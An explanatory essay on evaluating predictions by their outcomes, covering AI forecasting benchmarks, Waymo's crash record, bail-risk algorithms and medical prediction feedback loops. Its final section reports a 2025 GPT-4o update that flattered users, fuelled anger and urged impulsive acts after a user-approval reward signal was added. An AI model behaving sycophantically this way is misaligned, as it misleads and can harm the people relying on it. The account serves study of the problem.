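If a forecast made without leaked information is 40% and the event happens, the Brier score is 0.36. If leaked information about the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That improvement is 75% of what the forecaster would gain from knowing the answer.

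Researchers usually look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar check on five leading models, using only questions about events settled after each model's cutoff. Four still did better on the older questions, though they could not have memorised any of the answers. A model's general knowledge is freshest near its cutoff and gradually goes out of date, which produces the same pattern as a leak.

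Zhang and Stadie proved that scores alone can't distinguish forecasting skill from memorised answers, however many questions there are. Researchers need an outside comparison, such as a similar model whose training ended before the events. They can also look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, where memorised answers run out, because outdated knowledge would make the error rise gradually.

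### Live questions and the price to beat

Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes most of these problems. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this every two weeks and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and many systems are given the platform's current forecast, or "market price", before they answer. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger (2025) found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied this price, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the market prices. Its good score on these questions was therefore mainly evidence that the market prices were accurate.

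By July 2026 several AI systems were forecasting at a level statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in a live contest that summer, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points.

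The market price is a harder baseline to beat than ignorance. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that a system that submitted the price it was shown would score about 71 on ForecastBench's index for these questions, where always saying 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own basic models scored about 68 with the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries. The two that came closest were the superforecasters and a system from Cassi AI. Commentators had singled out both before this analysis, so it is reasonable to test them without the correction, and both then beat the price significantly. Beating the price is much better evidence of their skill than good calibration would be.

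Forecasters can still benefit from gambling on live questions. For example, many events in a given year depend on the same election. If the race is evenly balanced, a forecaster who treats one result as certain will do very badly half the time, but will have a better chance of coming first than one who gives honest probabilities. With many systems competing, the winner may well be one that guessed the election correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that a single lucky guess can't determine the results in every period.

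## Driverless cars and the counting of rare crashes

Passengers can't follow how a driverless car's software chooses each manoeuvre, so its crash record is a large part of their evidence that it drives safely. Fatal crashes matter most, but they are so rare that it is hard to collect enough driving data to judge the risk of one. A driverless car can run for years without a fatal crash. In 2013 Americans drove about 92 million miles for each road death. Software five times as deadly as human drivers would still have a 58% chance of completing its first 10 million miles without a death.

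### How many miles a clean record takes

Suppose each mile carries the same small probability p of a death, and what happens on one mile has no effect on the others. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest death rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, we look for the p at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

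Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A system that has worked 300 times out of 300 may still fail once in a hundred. If the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on how safe the system seemed beforehand.

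*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

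Showing that the cars are somewhat safer takes far longer. If h is the human death rate and λ the lower rate of the cars, the number of miles needed is roughly

n = λ × ( (1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ) )²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of wrongly declaring an improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the distance. Kalra and Paddock's results for more common outcomes are much less daunting:

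| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Showing that driverless cars reduce deaths by only 5% would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving them before release. Larger improvements take fewer miles to show. If driverless cars cut deaths by 80%, an exact calculation gives an 87% chance of demonstrating some improvement within about 580 million miles.

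### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo, most of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Working back from its percentages gives these counts:

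| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, and those involving pedestrians by 93%. Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Usually the other vehicle runs into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's own mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place.

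The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. The researchers started with the crash reports that federal regulators require from every company running driverless cars. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and cases where a person was driving, which left 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Many of these were trivial, so the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a famous name. Only 159 crashes passed or might have passed this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

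Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

### What the record shows about deaths

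Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data. This is weak evidence, because human drivers would average only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance and would have none about a third of the time.

There have been fatal crashes since. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, describes one in San Francisco in January 2025 that involved an empty driverless car. That September, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, slowed to turn into a car park and gave way to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit it from behind, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The impact threw the rider into the path of another car, and he died in hospital. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover, in which a car hit a man and knocked him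 into a Waymo.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its category of serious injury or death includes only three crashes up to June 2026. The number of fatal crashes by then was therefore probably two or three, though it could be higher if Waymo was still waiting for a police report on another.

The IIHS data give a rough benchmark for human drivers, who were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in these areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The chance of two or fewer would have been about 6%, and the chance of three or fewer about 15%. Neither probability is below the usual 5% threshold, and Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough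 for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the exact number of fatal crashes. A record of two is about five times as likely if Waymo's fatal crash rate is 80% below that of human drivers as it is if the rates are equal. A record of three is about equally likely in either case. Waymo probably prevents deaths, since its cars rarely have serious crashes and fatal crashes are the extreme form of these. But this conclusion relies on the injury figures, because the deaths alone can't yet support it.

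### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars could be extremely safe or fairly dangerous without visibly changing a city's total crash deaths, because they drive a small share of its miles. Some critics nevertheless cite these totals. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that San Francisco had 26 crash deaths in 2023 and 27 in 2025, and that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023. But in 2023 Waymo drove only about one in 3,700 of the miles on ordinary streets in the Phoenix area. Even if its cars drove 5% of San Francisco's miles and were never in a fatal crash, they would prevent about one death a year, while chance alone moves the annual total by about five in either direction.

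Deciding which human drivers to compare the cars with is harder. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a passenger who would otherwise ride with a careful driver may gain less than the average suggests. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change safety on today's roads. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so there is no crash rate for them. Insurance claims allow a comparison with newer cars, which have better safety features. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, according to a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re.

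Waymo's cars also drive many miles empty, on the way to a passenger or a charging station. Teoh and colleagues found that the car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to be hurt. This explains some of the fall in injuries but not the equally large fall in airbag crashes, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

The human figures are incomplete too. Federal researchers estimate that people fail to report 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for missing reports. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, where the reductions are just as large. IIHS instead discarded Waymo crashes that people would not have reported. That relies on the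 researchers' judgement, but they seem to have been cautious, since the federal records show police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they were sure someone would report.

The choice of area makes a larger difference. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, and includes the estimate of unreported injuries. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and counts only crashes that police recorded. The size of Waymo's improvement over human drivers therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. But even with the numbers least favourable to Waymo, which are the company's own count of its injury crashes and the lower human rate from IIHS, Waymo's rate is 47% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and at least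 50% lower in Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

Both comparisons leave out motorways, and Waymo's main cities have almost no snow. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that IIHS counted were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Comparing the same districts removes part of this difference. But a good record on mapped city streets is weak evidence of safety on icy rural roads, just as good forecasts of ordinary weather were weak evidence that forecasts of record-breaking weather would be good.

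In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not ready for motorways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, as Understanding AI reports. Because nothing hit the Waymo, the company's comparison with human drivers would miss a crash like this even on an ordinary street. It includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, to match the police data on human drivers.

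Waymo also has a stake in the result. It publishes the underlying data, its methods have passed peer review, and IIHS reached a similar conclusion using a different method. But both analyses depend on mileage that Waymo chose to release and on crash reports that it wrote. Federal rules require the reports, but regulators found that Cruise, a rival company, had failed to report fully on a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. No other US company publishes comparable mileage, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for the rest of the industry. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey called the results good on a limited scale but said the federal data system could not keep up with a large expansion.

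### Old miles and new software

The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software. Waymo defends combining them by arguing that smaller samples give less certain results and that recent miles make up most of the total. Researchers have long grouped different manufacturers' systems in studies of automatic braking. Combining versions is reasonable for judging what Waymo's cars have done so far, but a passenger today rides with the current version, and an update could make it worse.

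Common crashes can reveal a bad update fairly quickly. Waymo (2026) said in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At their usual rate, that means about 11 injury crashes in four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 21, an increase that would rarely happen by chance.

Deaths are too rare to judge a new version on one quarter's driving. Waymo's total rose by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. By the rule of three, a new version that drove all of those miles without a fatal crash could still have a fatal crash rate about 2.7 times the human one. Serious injuries are a better measure for the same quarter. The number of serious crashes expected from human drivers rose by about eight, while Waymo's count stayed at three. That count may be missing a few recent crashes, because Waymo does not classify a crash as serious until it has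 the police report.

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, but thousands of cars with the same software can fail together. In April 2026 robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on motorways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A power cut in San Francisco had already stalled many Waymos at once. A large fleet may drive a million miles in two days without encountering any such event, though one car driving that far over several years could encounter several.

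### Learning about rare crashes sooner

Near-misses are far more common than crashes, and a driverless car's sensors can record all of them. In supervised testing, a person takes over when a crash seems likely, and developers then work out what the car would have done if left alone. But researchers can use near-misses to estimate deaths only if they know how many near-misses occur for each death, and the ratio for human drivers may not apply to software.

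Waymo's crashes show how inaccurate it can be to estimate the number of serious crashes from the number of injury crashes. For human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about ten serious ones, but there were three. The estimate made the cars look more dangerous than they were. The same method would make a system look much too safe if it avoided small bumps but occasionally failed to see a lorry.

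Simulation lets researchers test software on fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software does not make the errors that lead people to cause fatal crashes, but it can't reveal errors that people don't make. In the Cruise case, another vehicle had thrown a woman into the path of the driverless car, which stopped on top of her and then pulled over with her still underneath. Records of human crashes are unlikely to include anything similar.

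Researchers can sometimes extrapolate from many ordinary cases to a rare one. Hydrologists, for example, estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from each year's highest river level over a few decades. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied a similar idea to language models. For each test question, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer. This probability can be measurable even when it is too small for any harmful answer to appear in testing. They then looked at how the highest probability in a sample of questions rose as the sample grew.

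Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 100 chance. The number of zeros in the odds halves each time, so the trend suggests that the riskiest of 100,000 questions would have a 1 in 10 chance. A tester who only counted harmful answers would probably have seen none in the first 10,000. By the rule of three, the tester could then have concluded only that the average rate was probably below 0.03%. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. The behaviours they studied included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis.

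The forecast depends on the later questions being of the same kind as the test questions. A user who searches for a weak point may find one much sooner than forecast. For cars, the equivalent measurement might be how close each one comes to the pedestrians it passes. A trend in those distances could give early warning of ordinary collisions, but it would not have warned Cruise that its car would drive on with someone trapped underneath.

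## Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

A driverless car's crashes go on record whatever its software decided, and researchers can compare them with the crashes of people driving in the same cities. With some other decisions, such as bail, the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial. The judge has to predict whether the defendant would come back to court and, in most states, whether they would commit a crime in the meantime. The court finds out only if the judge releases the defendant, because someone held in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date.

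Judging a decision to jail a defendant before trial by its results requires knowing what the defendant would have done if released, whereas weather forecasters can see what the weather did whatever they predicted.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, asked whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than New York City judges. They used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released roughly three-quarters of them, and about 15% of those released failed to appear in court. The algorithm added up the outputs of a long series of small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. Nobody can usefully follow that calculation, so a court would have to judge the algorithm by its results.

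Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those they released failed to appear in court. These outcomes were observed, but it is much harder to find out what would happen if the algorithm made all the decisions, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody saw what those people would have done if released.

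### The missing part of the record

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The "labels" are the outcomes, which exist only for cases that an earlier decision-maker selected. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. D'Amour could check whether borrowers had repaid when the algorithm rejected applicants the loan officer had approved, but not when it approved applicants the officer had rejected, because they had never received loans.

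Judges see things that the data leave out. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, gives expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as examples. The obvious way to fill in the missing outcomes may therefore be wrong, because it assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same criminal record, age and charge.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the data. The judge releases the 50 whose relatives came to court, and 5 of them (10%) later fail to appear. The judge jails the other 50, of whom 20 (40%) would have failed to appear if released. An algorithm that learns from the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for the whole group, when the true figure is 25%. It will recommend releasing all of them, and nobody can find the error in the records, because they don't show what the jailed defendants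 would have done.

But if the judge's impressions are worthless, the repair works well, because the jailed and released defendants really are alike. We can't tell from one judge's records whether the impressions are worthless.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release many more people than others. New York assigns cases largely by who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see much the same mix of defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues used this to test the algorithm on observed outcomes.

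Suppose that out of every 1,000 defendants, lenient judges release 850, of whom 130 fail to appear, and strict judges release 750, of whom 105 fail to appear. The strict judges prevent 25 failures by jailing 100 more people. Now suppose the algorithm jails the 100 people it ranks as riskiest among the 850 whom the lenient judges released. Their outcomes are known because they were released. If 40 of them failed to appear, the algorithm would have prevented 40 failures while jailing as many people as the strict judges did.

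Holding the number of releases equal matters, because anyone can reduce missed court dates by jailing more people. The method can show what happens when the algorithm is stricter than the lenient judges, but it can't show what happens when the algorithm releases the kinds of defendants that even the most lenient judge would jail, because nobody knows how they behave when free.

In their best-known simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues used the algorithm's decisions for every defendant. Failures to appear in court, which they call "crime" in these figures, fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed. Alternatively, the number jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear. This was the only risk that judges were then supposed to consider under New York law. Because the simulation released some people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate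 their outcomes from released defendants with similar records. The figures therefore rest partly on the method that failed in the example of the 100 defendants, and the comparison of judges is stronger evidence.

That comparison assumes that cases reach lenient and strict judges more or less at random, and that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at reading signals missing from the data. If lenient judges were better, the 850 people they released would be unusually safe, and the algorithm would get credit for the judges' insight. Even if both assumptions hold, the comparison tests the algorithm only on a list from which a judge has already removed some people, which may be easier than starting with everyone.

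Judges may also have aims that the algorithm ignores. A judge who jails a defendant likely to return to court may be worried about violence or about treating racial groups fairly. In simulations, Kleinberg and colleagues found that using the algorithm reduced every category of crime, including violent crime, and could do so while also reducing racial disparities.

Later work on the same city supports part of their conclusion. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. If so, the judges' private information can't fully explain why they disagree with the algorithm. But courts might still not do better with an algorithm, since most judges might not make such mistakes and those who do might ignore its advice.

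### Predictions that change what they predict

When a judge denies bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. In a hospital, acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, making an accurate prediction look wrong or a harmful one look right.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm that goes off when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, is likely to have a severe drop in blood pressure within six hours. Suppose the alarm puts the risk at 60% for 100 patients, and 60 of them really would have the drop without extra treatment. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, and only 20 have the drop. Anyone who compares the predicted 60% with the observed 20% will conclude that the alarm exaggerates the risk threefold. The prediction was self-defeating because it prompted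 the treatment that prevented the other 40 cases. The more effective the treatment is, the less accurate the alarm looks, and a hospital might well switch it off as a result.

Self-fulfilling predictions are more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example. A medical centre treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

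An example shows why the centre might not notice the harm. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that 70 with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with radiotherapy and 30 without it. The new policy therefore causes 20 more deaths over the six months. Researchers often rate such a model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Under the new policy the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70, which makes it look better, because more of the patients with a poor prognosis die.

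A rise in AUC would be a good sign if the centre had previously treated nobody and now treated patients with good prospects, because it would mean that those patients were doing better. So the score can't be interpreted without knowing what doctors did before they had the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used theory and simulation, with no patient data, and their proofs cover a simple case with two kinds of patient and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. But in their simulations, harmful models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and some of those models raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

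They also proved that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has done nothing for patients. If patients with a predicted risk of 60% still have the bad outcome 60% of the time after doctors start using the model, then either doctors treated them as they would have anyway or the change in treatment had no effect. So good calibration, though reasonable to ask of a rain forecast, can be a sign of failure in a prediction meant to lead to action.

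Retraining the model on recent data can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on the next five years of records, the prediction falls to 0%. If the machines have improved in the meantime, nobody finds out that these patients could now survive.

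A prediction can prevent learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* discusses predictions that change only how an outcome comes about. A patient who was certain to die might die because doctors withdrew treatment after a bleak prognosis. The prognosis was correct, but the death is no evidence for it, because the patient would have died after the withdrawal even if the prognosis had been wrong.

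### Trials of court risk scores

The most direct remedy is to choose at random who gets the prediction. In a hospital, that usually means a cluster trial, in which some wards or teams use the model and others don't. Researchers then compare how the patients fared, without considering the model's accuracy.

Two such trials have tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that many US courts use. It is far simpler than the New York algorithm. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime, and commit a new violent crime. Local rules turn these ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to release each defendant or require cash bail, and saw the score in a random half of the cases.

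Random assignment doesn't reveal how people on whom the judge imposed bail would have behaved without it. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, proved that researchers can still calculate whether the score reduced the judge's mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Released | Released and returned to court | Released and missed court |
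|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score | 700 | 560 | 140 |
| Judge with the score | 720 | 590 | 130 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would return to court if released. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge needlessly imposes bail on N − 560 people without the score and N − 590 with it, which is 30 fewer whatever N is. The judge also wrongly releases 10 fewer people with the score, so it has prevented 40 mistakes.

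Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the real trial. The judge agreed with the score's recommendation about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but the rate of mistakes did not clearly change. With fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the trial could easily have missed an improvement of a few percentage points.

The researchers also asked how the score would have done without a judge, although no court had tried this. They looked at the 943 cases in which the judge was not given the score. In 195 of them, the judge released someone for whom the score recommended bail, and those outcomes are known. In another 89, the judge required bail where the score recommended release, and the score might have been right every time or wrong every time. The answer is therefore a range, which data from the other half of the trial narrow. Even so, following the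 score alone would have led to significantly more mistakes than the judge made, both for missed court dates and for violent crime.

I would not read much into that last comparison if "mistake" counts both kinds of error equally. The score recommended bail in 36% of those cases, and the judge required it in 25%. When few people commit a violent crime, almost every bail order counts as a mistake, so the more lenient decision-maker is likely to make fewer mistakes. A court that thought one violent crime was as bad as twenty needless bail orders might reach a different conclusion from the same data.

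*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 people at their first arrest. The score did change decisions in this trial, where, by the paper's counts, judges released about 18% of people without it and 24% with it.

Raw outcomes from Utah show how a record can mislead. In cases where judges did not see the score, police rearrested 9.8% of people within two years when the judge released them and the score also recommended release. The figure was 23.1% when the judge required cash bail and the score recommended against release. The difference could mean that bail made people more likely to offend, or that judges required it from people who were already riskier.

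Even a perfect trial gives only averages. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four kinds: those who would not offend either way, those who would offend either way, those who would offend only if released, and those who would offend only if given bail. Suppose a trial finds that 30% of defendants offend after release and 20% after bail. Bail may have stopped 10% from offending and caused nobody to offend, or it may have stopped 30% and caused another 20% to offend. Both possibilities fit the results, so no trial of this kind can show whether bail was the right decision for a particular person.

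Trials are also expensive, and it can be unethical to withhold a prediction that doctors believe in. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a trial may take several years, by which time the patients, the treatments and the model may all have changed. The Dane County calculation also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that one person's outcome doesn't depend on decisions about others. The first assumption would be false if judges told defendants their scores.

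The trials tested a cruder score than the New York simulation did and left the decision with a judge who could ignore it, so their results don't necessarily contradict the simulation's large gains. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on real decisions, and that judges often override them.

### Reweighting past decisions

When a trial is impossible, researchers can sometimes get an answer from decisions already on file. Suppose a company has handled 1,000 cases and chose option B at random in 20% of them. Of those 200 cases, 150 went well. Each one stands for five cases, because B had a one-in-five chance of being chosen, so the estimated success rate of always choosing B is

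150 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 75%

With 200 cases, chance alone could move B's rate by about 6 points in either direction. The company also needs the same figure for option A. If 560 of the other 800 cases went well, A's rate is 560 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 70%. B looks 5 points better, but it could still be slightly worse.

So far this is the same as taking the average for each option. Reweighting becomes useful when the chance of choosing B varied from case to case. Suppose staff chose B more often for mild cases:

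| Cases | Number | Chance of choosing B | B chosen | Went well | Estimated successes if always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 600 | 30% | 180 | 162 | 162 / 0.3 = 540 |
| Severe | 400 | 5% | 20 | 8 | 8 / 0.05 = 160 |

B succeeded in 170 of the 200 cases where staff chose it, or 85%, but most of those cases were mild. Reweighting gives (540 + 160) / 1,000 = 70%, the success rate the company should expect if it uses B for everyone.

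The correction makes the estimate sensitive to individual severe cases. Each one now stands for 20 others, so a single extra success among them would raise the estimate by 2 points. If the chance of choosing B for severe cases had been zero, the formula would divide by zero, and no amount of data on mild cases could show how B works for severe ones. An AI system that always makes the same choice in the same kind of case leaves this sort of record. Its owners can learn about the alternative only if they sometimes choose it on purpose, which may be unacceptable in a hospital or a court.

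Researchers also have to know the probability of each decision. A computer can log these probabilities, but judges don't decide at random, so researchers have to use everything the judge knew to estimate how likely the judge was to release each person. Utah is unusually well suited to this because judges there make the first decision from paper files, without a hearing. Imai and colleagues obtained the files, including the police officer's written account of each arrest, and used a language model to turn those accounts into numbers. In most courts the judge also sees the defendant, and the estimates would leave out whatever the judge noticed in person.

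*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* similarly proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Their outcomes could show that a prognosis was too bleak. However, doctors probably had a reason for treating these patients, who may have been stronger than their records suggested.

### Blaming the wrong decision

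Most people who judge an adviser by results do none of these calculations and just decide whom to credit or blame for what happened. Baron and Hershey's students showed this outcome bias when they rated the same bypass operation lower because the patient had died. In bail decisions, the bias applies almost entirely to mistaken releases, because a released defendant who commits a violent crime may end up in the news, while jailing a defendant for no good reason leaves no evidence of the error. A judge who wants to avoid blame will therefore jail too many people.

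An algorithm can change bail decisions without improving anyone's predictions. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 50%. Albright suggests that judges were more willing to be lenient because they could point to the recommendation if the defendant went on to commit a crime. So if results improve after a court adopts an algorithm, the reason may be that judges feel safer releasing people. In that case, a recommendation based on much weaker predictions might have worked nearly as well.

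Assigning blame is even harder when several advisers contribute to one result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play six rounds of a naval battle game. Every minute for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. The player then decided how many to send on each task, and saw the final score when the round ended.

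The timing of the defence mattered most, and players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack made less difference, but after a bad round, players who had been attacking early often switched to attacking late and left their defence as it was. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the advice. Players also became more cautious in general after heavy losses.

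The experiment was small and had no version with immediate feedback or a single adviser, so it can't show that the delay or the second adviser caused the confusion. The researchers inferred blame from how people played and did not analyse the explanations they had collected. The best strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games.

The researchers used well-trained advisers in the medium and hard rounds and poorly trained ones in the easy rounds, where scores tended to be higher. A player who rated the advisers by the final score would probably have been misled into preferring the poorly trained ones.

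## The ChatGPT update that users liked in trials

A company that runs a chatbot can give two versions of it to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results, which courts can seldom do. Software firms call this comparison an A/B test. OpenAI ran one on an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the users seemed to like the update. The company released it in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please and agree "sycophancy".

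### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to ChatGPT. The model writes answers, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

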